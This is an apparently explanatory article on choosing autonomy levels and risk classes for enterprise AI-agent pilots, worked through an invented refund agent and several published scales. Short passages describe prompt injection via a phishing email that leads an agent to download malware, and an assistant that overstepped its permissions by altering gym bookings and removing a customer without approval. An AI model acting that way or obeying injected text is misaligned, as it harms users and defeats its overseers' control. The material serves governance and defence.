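# Setting the starting autonomy level and risk class of an AI agent in an enterprise pilot

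## The two decisions made before an agent pilot

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about a late parcel, an agent can look up the order, write to the courier and change the delivery address. Organisations usually try an agent first in a pilot, a limited run on real work. Before the pilot starts, they must decide how much the agent may do without a person and how much harm it could cause in that job.

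The judgement about harm gives the agent a risk class, which is a category of possible harm that determines the scrutiny and controls the agent needs. Many publications use the term "risk tier". The judgement about independence sets the agent's starting posture, which is its autonomy level, permissions and controls on the first day. The rationale is the written argument for both, with its evidence.

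A team has to work on the two decisions together. An agent that can only read records can do less damage than one that can delete them, so its permissions affect its risk class, and the risk class in turn limits the permissions it should have. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, puts the technical design before the final risk classification, which then caps the agent's initial authority. A team that wants a lower risk class can go back and remove a tool from the design.

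More organisations now face these decisions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of companies in which 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The 2026 figures are based on respondents' own accounts of what their employers run, collected in May and June.

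According to the World Economic Forum's May 2026 playbook, organisations can increasingly state what an agent is capable of but often have no consistent way to determine what it is authorised to do in a given workflow. This finding comes from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, so there is no count of how many firms have the problem. American banks cannot simply rely on their existing rules for models either. The federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026).

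### How an agent acts

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features as some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The World Economic Forum excludes workflows whose every step is scripted in advance, because those are automation, however complicated.

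An agent's language model produces only text. Developers give it instructions, a goal and a description of each available tool. A tool is a piece of software with defined inputs, such as a function that looks up an order by its number. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs, the program around the model, called the harness, sends the request to the relevant system. The request carries a credential (a key or account identity) that identifies the caller. If the credential permits the action, the system carries it out and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the model's input, the model produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

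In an invented example that later sections also use, a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds the purchase in the order database, compares it with the refund policy and drafts a reply. It could also call the retailer's internal payment service with an order number and an amount, which would move money out of the retailer's account.

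Unlike a badly worded answer, a mistake in this cycle changes records and balances. IMDA lists calls to tools that do not exist, calls to the wrong tool, and calls to the right tool with the wrong input. For the retailer, a wrong input could mean refunding the whole order when only one item broke. Outsiders can also put instructions to the model in text the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its international partners, describes a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A refund request could carry such instructions too, since anyone can write one.

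### What a pilot adds to a demonstration

A demonstration shows whether the agent can do the task. The team picks the cases, the data are copied or invented, and a wrong refund loses no money. In a pilot, the agent works with real records and real users within a limited scope, and its mistakes have consequences. Thorough testing in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the working one, reduces the difference between a demonstration and a pilot. But as the World Economic Forum points out, a sandbox does not fully reproduce the partial information, failing tools and changing user behaviour of live operation.

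The limits on scope therefore need as much thought as the agent itself. IMDA suggests controlling exposure by limiting who can use the agent, which tools it can call and which systems it can reach. Its case study of Singapore's Government Technology Agency includes all three controls. When the agency introduced two coding assistants in October 2025, it offered them only to its own employees. It did not allow connections to servers that supply extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. It also restricted the assistants to systems that were not critical infrastructure and involved lower levels of data access. The agency planned to add wider groups of users and a vetted route to outside tools in a later phase.

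Official advice on what to pilot is cautious. In announcing its guidance, ASD (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The World Economic Forum recommends starting with workflows in which errors do little harm and staff can reverse them without lasting effect. Reversibility here means whether someone can undo an action and how much money or effort that takes. The refund agent fits this advice only in part. An employee can discard a bad draft in a second, but under the example's assumptions, money paid out by mistake cannot be recovered. Whether the pilot is cautious therefore depends on which tools the retailer switches on.

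### Capability, authority, autonomy level and risk class

Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. Authority is the set of permissions it holds, such as permission to read, write, send or pay. Even an agent running on the strongest model cannot alter a document store if it has read-only access. A crude agent that matches invoice numbers to amounts and pays the invoices can empty an account.

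A single agent can also be capable of an action it has no authority to take. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a broker but isn't permitted to place an order. The paper also separates authority from the role that a prompt assigns. An instruction such as "you are an assistant and never issue refunds" may steer the model, but the payment credential still works. IMDA therefore prefers using access controls to block a tool call over using a prompt to tell the model not to make it.

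A small incident from August 2026 shows what can happen without such a barrier. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant modified an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The booking system evidently accepted the changes, so the assistant had the capability to make them, but nobody had given it the authority.

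Authority also covers more than access to systems. The World Economic Forum includes permission to represent the organisation and, where explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. A refund agent that cannot access the payment service but is allowed to send its own replies could still promise a customer $80.

The autonomy level describes how far an agent may decide and act without a person directing or approving each step. Several published scales divide autonomy into numbered levels. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from authority using the example of two software engineering agents. One may search and read any file on its own to diagnose a fault, but cannot write anything. The other may browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step. The first agent therefore has more autonomy but less authority than the second. An approval gate is a point at which an agent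 must stop until a person accepts, edits or rejects its proposed action. A team can add or remove a gate without changing the model.

The same model can follow a detailed procedure in one department and choose its own steps in another, so capability does not determine autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore gives enterprises one set of levels for what an agent can technically do and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for turning organisational objectives into agent deployments, requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. An organisation may properly authorise less than its technology could support.

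Terms vary across these publications. IMDA, for example, uses "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it. That usage works once the tools and permissions are in place, but it is less helpful before a pilot, when the organisation is still choosing which of the agent's abilities to switch on.

Risk class depends on the work as well as the agent. A very capable model that summarises internal meetings belongs in a lower class than a less capable one that executes financial transactions. Two agents with the same permissions can also carry different risks. If both can write to a calendar, one might put a staff meeting in the wrong slot, which someone can fix by moving it, while the other might book a patient's treatment for the wrong date.

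Low autonomy does not guarantee low risk. In a case study in IMDA's framework, agents at Bank of Singapore draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, they make no decisions, and people validate the results. But they read tax submissions and property documents, and a leak of those would be serious even if a reviewer had approved every memo. Scoring methods that combine such factors into a risk class differ in how much weight they give each one.

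### Why the deployment is the unit

All these contrasts depend on how an organisation has set the agent up. The unit to judge is therefore the deployment, meaning one agent as configured in one workflow, with its model version, tools, credentials, controls and owner. Hsu and colleagues use this unit rather than the vendor, product or model release, and they also record the operating environment and when the configuration was in force. A vendor's documents can establish what a product is able to do, but the customer's settings determine what the installed copy can reach. In Hsu and colleagues' example, an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

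The paper is a working draft for financial services, but its argument does not depend on banking. The World Economic Forum uses the same unit for enterprises in general and ties each written authorisation to a specific workflow, so one agent product may need several authorisations. It notes that the same agent can present very different risks depending on whether it can send external messages, modify records, export data or trigger payments. Under the Forum's playbook, several agents working together on a task count as one deployment. A vendor's security assessment of the refund product would still be useful evidence for the retailer, but it would not show whether the retailer's payment credential has a limit per refund.

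Judging each deployment separately can be slow and can miss faults that agents share. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared internal platform. Fully reviewing every agent would be slow at that scale. An overly broad credential template would affect every agent built from it, but might not appear in any agent's individual file. The draft would therefore also assess the platform, as a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, and let each agent's record refer to that assessment. This is still a proposal, and it relies on the platform enforcing its ceiling in software. A retailer with a single pilot can do without the platform assessment, though it should know which components the agent shares with other systems.

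A deployment is also specific to a point in time, because a new model version, an added tool or a credential with wider access can change what the agent might do. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent can outgrow its limits without anyone deciding that it should.

### The refund agent in figures

The retailer, its agent and all the numbers below are invented. They stay the same throughout so that readers can compare different methods on one case.

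| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 1,000 a week |
| Mean refund | $80 |
| Loss from a wrong refund | The full amount |
| Cost of a reviewer | $30 an hour |
| Time to review one case | 3 minutes |

If every request ended in a refund, refunds would total $80,000 a week. Reviewing every case takes 50 hours and costs $1,500 a week, or $1.50 per case.

The figures leave out the cost of refusing a customer who was owed money and the cost of delay while a request waits for a reviewer. The mean also hides the spread, and a single refund on an expensive order could cost as much as dozens of ordinary ones.

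The retailer could use the same model in at least three different deployments. In a drafting deployment, the agent reads order records and writes replies, and employees send the replies and make the payments. In an approval deployment, the agent also prepares each refund, and the payment service releases the money only after a reviewer accepts it. In a paying deployment, the agent issues refunds itself and staff check the records afterwards. The agent has the same capability in all three deployments but different levels of authority and autonomy. Only the paying deployment lets a wrong refund leave the account before anyone has a chance to stop it. The approval deployment provides that chance in every case, but requires more than one full-time employee.

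## How autonomy levels are defined

Numbered scales for the independence of machines are much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control, in a study of remotely operated undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separated acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own range from manual to automatic. A system could therefore collect data by itself while a person made every decision.

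The best-known scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016, which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, for example, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must stay engaged and watch the road. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, credits the SAE levels with giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a shared vocabulary. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that organisations deploying AI agents do not have one yet. Several groups have proposed scales for AI agents, but these do not all measure the same thing.

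### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they describe how, at each level, the same agent with the same tools handles a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

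At L1 the user is an operator who plans the research, finds the reports and reads them. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any point.

At L3, the user is a consultant and the agent does most of the planning and work. The agent asks the user which areas to explore and whether the references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to edit its output or take control directly. At L4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when a consequential action needs approval. At L5, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

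Each level also requires certain controls. At L1, the user must manage the planning and invoke or approve every action. L2 needs a way to hand control back and forth and a shared view of progress. L3 needs an interface for detailed feedback, since a choice between "approve" and "reject" conveys too little. L4 needs approval requests for consequential actions, with conditions that the user can change, and L5 needs the off switch. A team can check a product against this list before buying it, since software that gives the user no way to take over, for example, cannot run at L2.

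The scale defines each level by how people and agents interact, without considering the damage an agent could do. Feng and colleagues note that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval from the user.

They also propose a test for assigning a level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without user involvement and classify it as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold on all of them. If the agent falls short, they allow approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until it succeeds. This procedure finds the least help the agent needs, which depends on its capability. A refund agent that passed unaided would count as L5 even if the retailer made it wait for approval before every payment. For a pilot, the team should instead base the level on how it has configured the deployment.

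### What the organisation authorises

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, bases its levels on what an organisation authorises an agent to do and is willing to answer for. An agent should not operate at a level for which its owner won't accept accountability. The Allowed Autonomy Levels run from A1 to A5, and each has a short description of the human role.

- **A1, "hands on".** A person calls the agent for one bounded task and corrects any mistake directly.
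- **A2, "instructions on".** The agent supplies analysis or recommendations, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on".** The agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. An action needs a person's approval, must be reversible to a previous step, or must come with some mitigation.
- **A4, "mind on".** People set the goal, the criteria for success and the limits in advance. The agent then works without approval for individual steps, even when an action is irreversible.
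- **A5, "mind off".** People set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them without routine supervision.

The source of failure changes with the autonomy level. At A3, a failure is an unwanted action, which supervision may still contain. At A4, failures more often come from a badly specified goal or limit, because nobody is checking the steps. The researchers trace failures at A5 to governance and policy. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

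A higher autonomy level does not always give an agent more power to act. An A1 agent may execute a task when someone calls it, whereas an A2 agent only advises. The scope of the agent's influence grows between these two levels, from a single task to a person's decision. Reversibility matters most at A3, and the researchers warn that it depends heavily on the application. For example, a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, but commands to an industrial chemical process are not.

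### Who takes over when the agent cannot continue

Hsu and colleagues adapt their tiers from driving automation and other engineering scales. They define each tier by what the agent does and by its fallback, meaning the person or system that takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person performs the task | None needed, because the person is already doing the work |
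| T1 | Helps with individual actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task within strict bounds, while a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its bounds and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff that the agent requests |
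| T4 | Works within its bounds without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, which enters a tested safe state as far as possible and notifies a person afterwards |

If nobody has specified a deployment's bounds, fallback or permitted actions, it gets the status U, for unprofiled. The organisation then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

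A higher tier means less human involvement but not always more danger, as T3 and T4 show. The draft's example of T3 is an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. The main danger is that the person who receives an escalated alert may respond slowly or without understanding the case. At T4, a card-fraud system approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in, so safety depends on the rules that confine the system. Hsu and colleagues say that a well-designed T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable human fallback.

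The tier also depends on how people behave, so observation has to confirm what the configuration initially suggests. Hsu and colleagues reclassify a T2 deployment as T3 if its approval log shows that reviewers accept everything reflexively. A new pilot has no such log, so a T2 label on the first day is provisional.

### The refund agent on each scale

The retailer is comparing its drafting, approval and paying configurations. In the paying configuration, the payment service now rejects any refund by the agent above a fixed amount, and the agent passes those cases to an employee.

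Two simpler scales are useful for comparison. Reavis proposes six levels. The AI system takes no action at Level 0, needs approval for each action at Level 1 and for a whole plan or batch at Level 2. It acts alone within set boundaries at Level 3, acts alone across a broad scope at Level 4 and sets its own goals at Level 5. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) defines levels by the agent's action instead. The agent observes at L0, drafts at L1 and prepares an action for approval at L2. It executes reversible or low-risk actions at L3 and high-impact workflows at L4.

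| Scale | Drafts only | Pays after approval | Pays alone under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L4 | L4 |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Hsu and colleagues | T0 | T2 | T3 |
| Reavis | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| deVadoss | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The same level number means different things on different scales. A supplier that advertises a "level 2" refund agent could mean one that shares the work with an employee (Feng and colleagues), one that only gives advice (ExxonMobil) or one that pays refunds after approval (Hsu and colleagues). At level 2 on Reavis's scale, the employee might approve a batch of refunds without looking at each one.

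The scales also group the configurations differently. Feng and colleagues put both paying configurations at L4, because an employee is the approver in each and only the condition for seeking approval differs. The other scales separate them. The difference is large for the retailer, because moving from full approval to a cap would save some of the $1,500 a week it spends on review, but nobody would check the smaller refunds before they were paid. Depending on the cap, those refunds could make up much of the weekly maximum of $80,000.

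The agent's level also depends on how it handles large refunds. If it stopped at the cap and employees learned of the unpaid cases afterwards, there would be no handoff, so the deployment would fit T4 if the retailer had tested that stop. It would also move to L5, because employees could only watch the agent or switch it off. It would remain at A4 on the ExxonMobil scale.

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that A4 rating, because A3 permits unapproved actions that come with mitigation but sets no minimum for that mitigation. A cap limits the loss from each mistake, but it does not recover the money, and many small mistakes could add up.

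The drafting configuration raises a similar problem. It fits the definition of T0 because the agent only makes suggestions. But one of the draft's examples of T1 is a bank employee who asks for an email to a client, edits it and sends it, which is close to what the retailer's staff would do. On Feng and colleagues' scale, drafting is L1 if an employee asks for each reply, but closer to L2 if the agent works through the queue by itself and employees edit the results.

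Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Taken literally, that could be the customer with the cracked kettle, who approves nothing in any configuration. The table treats the employee as the user instead, which fits the scale's purpose better when an agent serves people outside the organisation.

These ambiguities matter more because there is no evidence yet that reviewers usually agree in practice. Hsu and colleagues list whether classifications are consistent among their open research questions, and the ExxonMobil researchers leave the variation in such judgements to future work. The retailer should therefore name the scale whenever it records a level, and add a plain sentence such as "an employee approves every refund before the payment service releases it".

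### Advice that people always follow

Suppose that after a few weeks in the drafting configuration, employees pay whatever amount the draft contains. A wrong figure would then be almost as likely to reach the customer as if the agent had made the payment itself. But the configuration has not changed, so the deployment would still have a low level on most of the scales.

The agent stays at A2 on the ExxonMobil scale. The researchers recognise that advice can "indirectly degrade human decisions", but the level records what the organisation has authorised, and the agent is still not authorised to act. The level is useful for establishing who is accountable for a payment, but less useful for predicting how many wrong refunds will go out.

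Hsu and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem with their rule that reflexive approval turns T2 into T3, but they state no equivalent rule for T0, where they regard the person as the operator. The same reasoning would suggest that an agent whose advice everyone follows has more autonomy in practice than its tier indicates. Such a rule would be difficult to apply, however, because an employee who sends a draft unchanged may have checked it and found it correct. A very accurate agent would also have a high acceptance rate. To distinguish careful checking from reflexive approval, the retailer would need to know what employees do with drafts that are wrong.

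An agent that recommends refunds still differs from one that pays them, even if employees always follow its advice. It holds no payment credential, so an attacker who manipulates it through a refund request still needs an employee to complete the payment. Employees also set the pace, so a software fault can't lead to hundreds of refunds being paid overnight. The retailer can restore proper checking without changing the software. It therefore makes sense to keep the agent's formal autonomy level and record separately how often staff depart from its advice.

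### Groups of agents

The retailer might also divide the work among three agents. The first reads the request and the order, the second decides the amount, and the third calls the payment service. Hsu and colleagues describe this pattern, in which agents together complete a transaction that none of them could complete alone. They would record the combined action and the points of control along the chain, and test the system as a whole. deVadoss warns that each agent may pass its own small test while the behaviour of the whole system goes largely unexamined. An agent can then receive another agent's confident mistake as input.

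Feng and colleagues' definition of a user is a particular problem here because it includes other AI agents. If a second agent approves each refund, the paying agent is at L4, just as it would be with an employee as approver. Every agent in the chain could therefore have a user closely directing it without any person taking part.

This broad definition helps engineers design the communication between agents. Feng and colleagues observe that a system of only L1 agents would stall because each would wait for instructions, while a system of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer. But an organisation authorising a deployment needs to know what the whole group can do without a person. Hsu and colleagues' tiers make this clearer because T2 and T3 specifically require a person. Three agents that handle refund payments among themselves would be at T4 if software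 enforced their bounds and they had a tested safe state, but they would be unprofiled if they had no specified fallback.

Capability can rise in the same way. The ExxonMobil researchers rated one of their systems a level higher than any of its individual agents, because the agents together could diagnose a fault and then repair it. A team that assessed only the individual agents would have rated the system too low.

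### One level for the agent or one for each action

Each of these scales gives a deployment a single level, a practice critics objected to long before language-model agents existed. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels for unmanned vehicles and considered them counterproductive.

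The task force's central argument was that a system performs several functions at once, and people may delegate some of them while keeping control of others. An unmanned aircraft can follow its route automatically while an operator decides what to do about an object on the ground, so it is at more than one autonomy level at once. The division of control can also change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing, so a level that is correct for one phase may be wrong for the next.

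The Defense Science Board task force also thought that developers had misread Sheridan. He had meant his levels as a way to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but developers had turned them into a roadmap on which each level was a harder technical goal than the last. According to the task force, this drew attention to the machine and away from its cooperation with people, and led to brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. This is the task force's judgement after observing military programmes, not the result of a controlled comparison. The task force proposed instead deciding for each function, user and phase whether a person or the computer should be responsible, and openly stating the trade-offs, such as the one between precise performance in expected situations and the ability to adapt to surprises.

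Some of this criticism is weaker against the newer scales. Feng and colleagues' scale starts from the user's role, and the ExxonMobil scale separates permission from technical progress, so the highest level is not the goal in either. The argument about simultaneous functions still applies. In the approval configuration, the refund agent reads order records without asking anyone but must wait for approval before it pays, so a single level cannot describe both functions.

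Hsu and colleagues argue that a single dimension is not enough for AI agents, because agents can do far more kinds of things than a car that carries passengers between two points. Their draft also states an agent's permitted and prohibited actions, working context and controls alongside its tier. They compare a fully autonomous agent that reads records with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The agent that reads records carries less risk if judged by its actions alone, although sensitive data could change that.

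Defenders of levels can answer the objection by assigning levels to actions instead of whole agents. Parasuraman and colleagues did something similar with their four functions, and the rule for A3 also requires approval, reversibility or mitigation for each action. Reavis suggests boundaries based on the type of action, the systems involved or the amount of money. In his example, an agent can approve expenses of up to $1,000 and must escalate larger ones. On his scale, the retailer could choose Level 3 for reading orders and Level 1 for paying refunds, and withhold any tool that changes a customer's bank details.

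Reavis leaves open whether setting a level for each action would make a scale unwieldy. Hsu and colleagues distinguish 12 classes of action, and combining those with five tiers gives 60 possible entries, even before considering context. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably identify consequential actions by itself, so a team would need to list them in advance.

A list of separate levels can also miss dangerous combinations of actions. Reading an order and sending a routine email are each harmless alone, but an agent that may do both without approval can send one customer's address to another. The team has to examine sequences of actions as well as single ones.

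The models behind such scales may also not describe how people behave. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him that this may be true of models of types and levels based on human information processing when they are applied to operators in complex systems. They report a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life. The four-function model is of this kind, so a more finely divided scale may still not predict how employees respond to an agent.

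Even so, an organisation may need one overall level for its approval process. Reavis, for instance, would let a business owner authorise a Level 1 system but require executive approval for Level 4. The retailer could list a level for each action and use the level of the least supervised consequential action as the overall level. If the agent may pay small refunds without approval, the deployment would count as Level 3, even if an employee approves everything else it does.

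## How a risk class is assigned

A risk class, unlike an autonomy level, depends on how much harm the agent could do. Most methods start by estimating the harm's severity and likelihood. IMDA, which calls severity "impact", treats risk as a function of the two.

If the harm is a sum of money, the team can multiply the estimates. Suppose all of the retailer's 1,000 weekly requests end in a refund. Each percentage point of wrong refunds means ten wrong payments a week, which together cost $800. An error rate of 3 percent would cost $2,400 a week, more than the $1,500 the retailer would spend on reviewing every case.

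Before a pilot, however, nobody has measured the error rate on real requests. The rate may also change, because a customer who finds a message that produces an undeserved refund can reuse it and share it. Some harms, such as a leak of customers' addresses, have no agreed price. Teams therefore usually sort deployments into classes by features they can see in the design.

### What agents add to severity and likelihood

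IMDA's framework has the most detailed official list of such features. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, IMDA launched it on 22 January 2026 as voluntary guidance, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a second edition, version 1.5, on 20 May. This edition added two factors, the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents that an outside party provides or operates.

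An agent's authority affects the severity of the harm it can do. IMDA considers whether the agent can write or only read, and also its range of tools, since an agent with a few predefined tools can do less harm than one that can operate any screen a person can. For the refund agent, the payment tool matters most.

Reversibility also affects severity. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that sends emails to outsiders. A change is hard to undo once it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An action that is reversible in principle can still cause lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake in time.

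Reach covers the systems and business processes an agent can affect. An agent connected to an outside company's software could leak data to that company or disrupt its service with too many requests. Data sensitivity also raises the risk, since an agent that reads personal records can expose them. IMDA considers this risk greater when the agent has persistent memory, because it may carry sensitive data from one session into another.

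Exposure to untrusted input affects the likelihood of harm. An agent that reads only a knowledge base maintained by colleagues is less open to prompt injection than one that reads the web. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which a team maps how untrusted data could move through a system. In the retailer's case, the customer's message enters the model's input, so both the drafted reply and any proposed payment depend on text from a stranger.

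IMDA's other likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and the difficulty of its task. IMDA lists access to external systems under both likelihood and impact, because attackers can reach the agent through those systems and the agent's mistakes can spread to them.

A list of separate factors, like a list of autonomy levels, can miss dangerous combinations. An attacker who wants customers' addresses needs an agent that can read the attacker's text, look up the addresses and send them somewhere. If the retailer removes any one of these abilities, that attack fails.

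Each organisation has to turn IMDA's factors into risk classes itself, because IMDA does not attach points or thresholds to them. Its May edition describes how the automation company Dayos did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The resulting class determined how much the agent could do alone. About 60 percent of requests fell into the lowest class, 30 percent into the middle and 10 percent into the highest.

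Dayos classed password resets as fully reversible and put them in the lowest risk class. But if the agent's reset gives an impostor access to an account, a second reset will not make the messages the impostor has already read private again. A team should therefore ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

### Twelve scores and three classes

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, Responsible AI Institute, July 2026) describes a more formal method. An assessor scores a deployment from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions.

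| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | A domain or business function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Full authority to execute transactions |
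| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | Enterprise-wide or public-facing |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
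| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

Temporal coupling is the degree to which one action sets off others, so that errors build up over time. Aggregation risk is the harm that can come from combining pieces of data that are harmless separately. Data egress means the routes by which data can leave.

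The assessor also picks one of the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, then calculates the average of the twelve scores and notes the highest. The published rules produce three classes:

- **Low.** Every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium.** The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High.** Any score is 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

Liu and colleagues make a single 3 enough for the high class so that many low scores can't hide a high one. Under their rules, the average can never help separate low from medium, as three cases show, although they keep it because they argue that it does.

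1. If the highest score is 1, all twelve scores are 1 and the average is exactly 1. The condition that it be below 1.5 is always met.
2. If the highest score is 2, the deployment is medium whether its average is 1.08 (one 2 and eleven 1s) or 2.00 (twelve 2s).
3. If the highest score is 3, the deployment is high, even with an average as low as 1.17.

An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low class. This is also true if the assessor leaves out dimensions that do not apply. The highest score therefore determines the class, except that L5 always means high.

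Liu and colleagues have one more rule, which raises agents at L3 and L4 to medium risk if their scores are "borderline between Medium and Low". They do not define a borderline score, and under the other rules no score falls between the two classes.

Their examples confirm that the average has no effect on the risk class. An assistant that answers questions from company documents averages 1.17, well below 1.5, but they class it as medium risk because it scores 2 on persistence and data sensitivity. None of their seven example agents is low risk. A low-risk agent would need to have no memory, even within a session, and handle only public or non-sensitive data, which rules out most agents a company would want to pilot.

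Another example does not fit the rubric. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, but they give their example transaction agent a 1 for action authority, the score for a read-only or advisory agent. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3. That correction alone would raise the total from 15 to 17, the average from 1.25 to 1.42 and the class from medium to high.

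Two other scores for the same agent are doubtful. It gets a 2 for persistence, but it keeps account history across sessions, which sounds like long-term memory. It gets a 1 for blast radius, but the discussion turns to customer-facing agents, and a public-facing agent scores 3. The researchers present the scores as illustrations of typical deployments, not assessments of real systems, but a team that copied the example could put a payment agent in the wrong class.

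### Scoring the refund agent

The retailer can now score its drafting and approval configurations. In both, the agent starts each request without any memory of earlier ones.

| Dimension | Drafts only | Pays after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress | 1 | 2 |
| The six other dimensions | 1 each | 1 each |
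| **Total** | **14** | **20** |
| **Average** | **1.17** | **1.67** |
| **Class** | **Medium** | **High** |

The drafting agent scores 2 on system reach because it uses the order database and the customer messaging system. It scores 2 on data sensitivity because customers' names, addresses and purchases are confidential. Its other scores are 1 because an employee can discard a bad draft and nothing leaves the company without that employee's involvement.

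The payment tool changes four scores. Action authority rises to 3 because the agent's tool call can now lead to a transaction. Blast radius rises to 3 because the effect reaches members of the public. Data egress becomes 2 because order details and amounts now also go to the payment service.

Reversibility is harder to score because a reviewer can reject a proposed refund at no cost, but the retailer cannot recover the money after payment. We score it 2 because refunds are only partly reversible. A stricter assessor would give it a 3, but the risk class would stay the same.

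The score of 3 for action authority also needs justifying, because the agent cannot release money by itself. The retailer has already counted the approval gate under autonomy, where the agent scores 1 because a person is involved in every payment. Counting the gate again under authority would credit the retailer twice for the same control, before it knows how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch. If an assessor lowered both authority and blast radius to 2 because of the gate, the class would fall to medium.

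The deployment is in the high risk class whether the agent needs approval for payments or pays alone. Removing the approval gate would raise the autonomy score, so the retailer needs the autonomy level as well as the risk class to describe the difference.

The rubric also has no dimension for transaction size or untrusted input, both of which matter to the retailer. A payment of $80 and one of $8 million both score 3 on action authority, so a cap on each refund would reduce the possible loss without changing that score. IMDA does consider untrusted input.

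### Maximum, average and weighted scores

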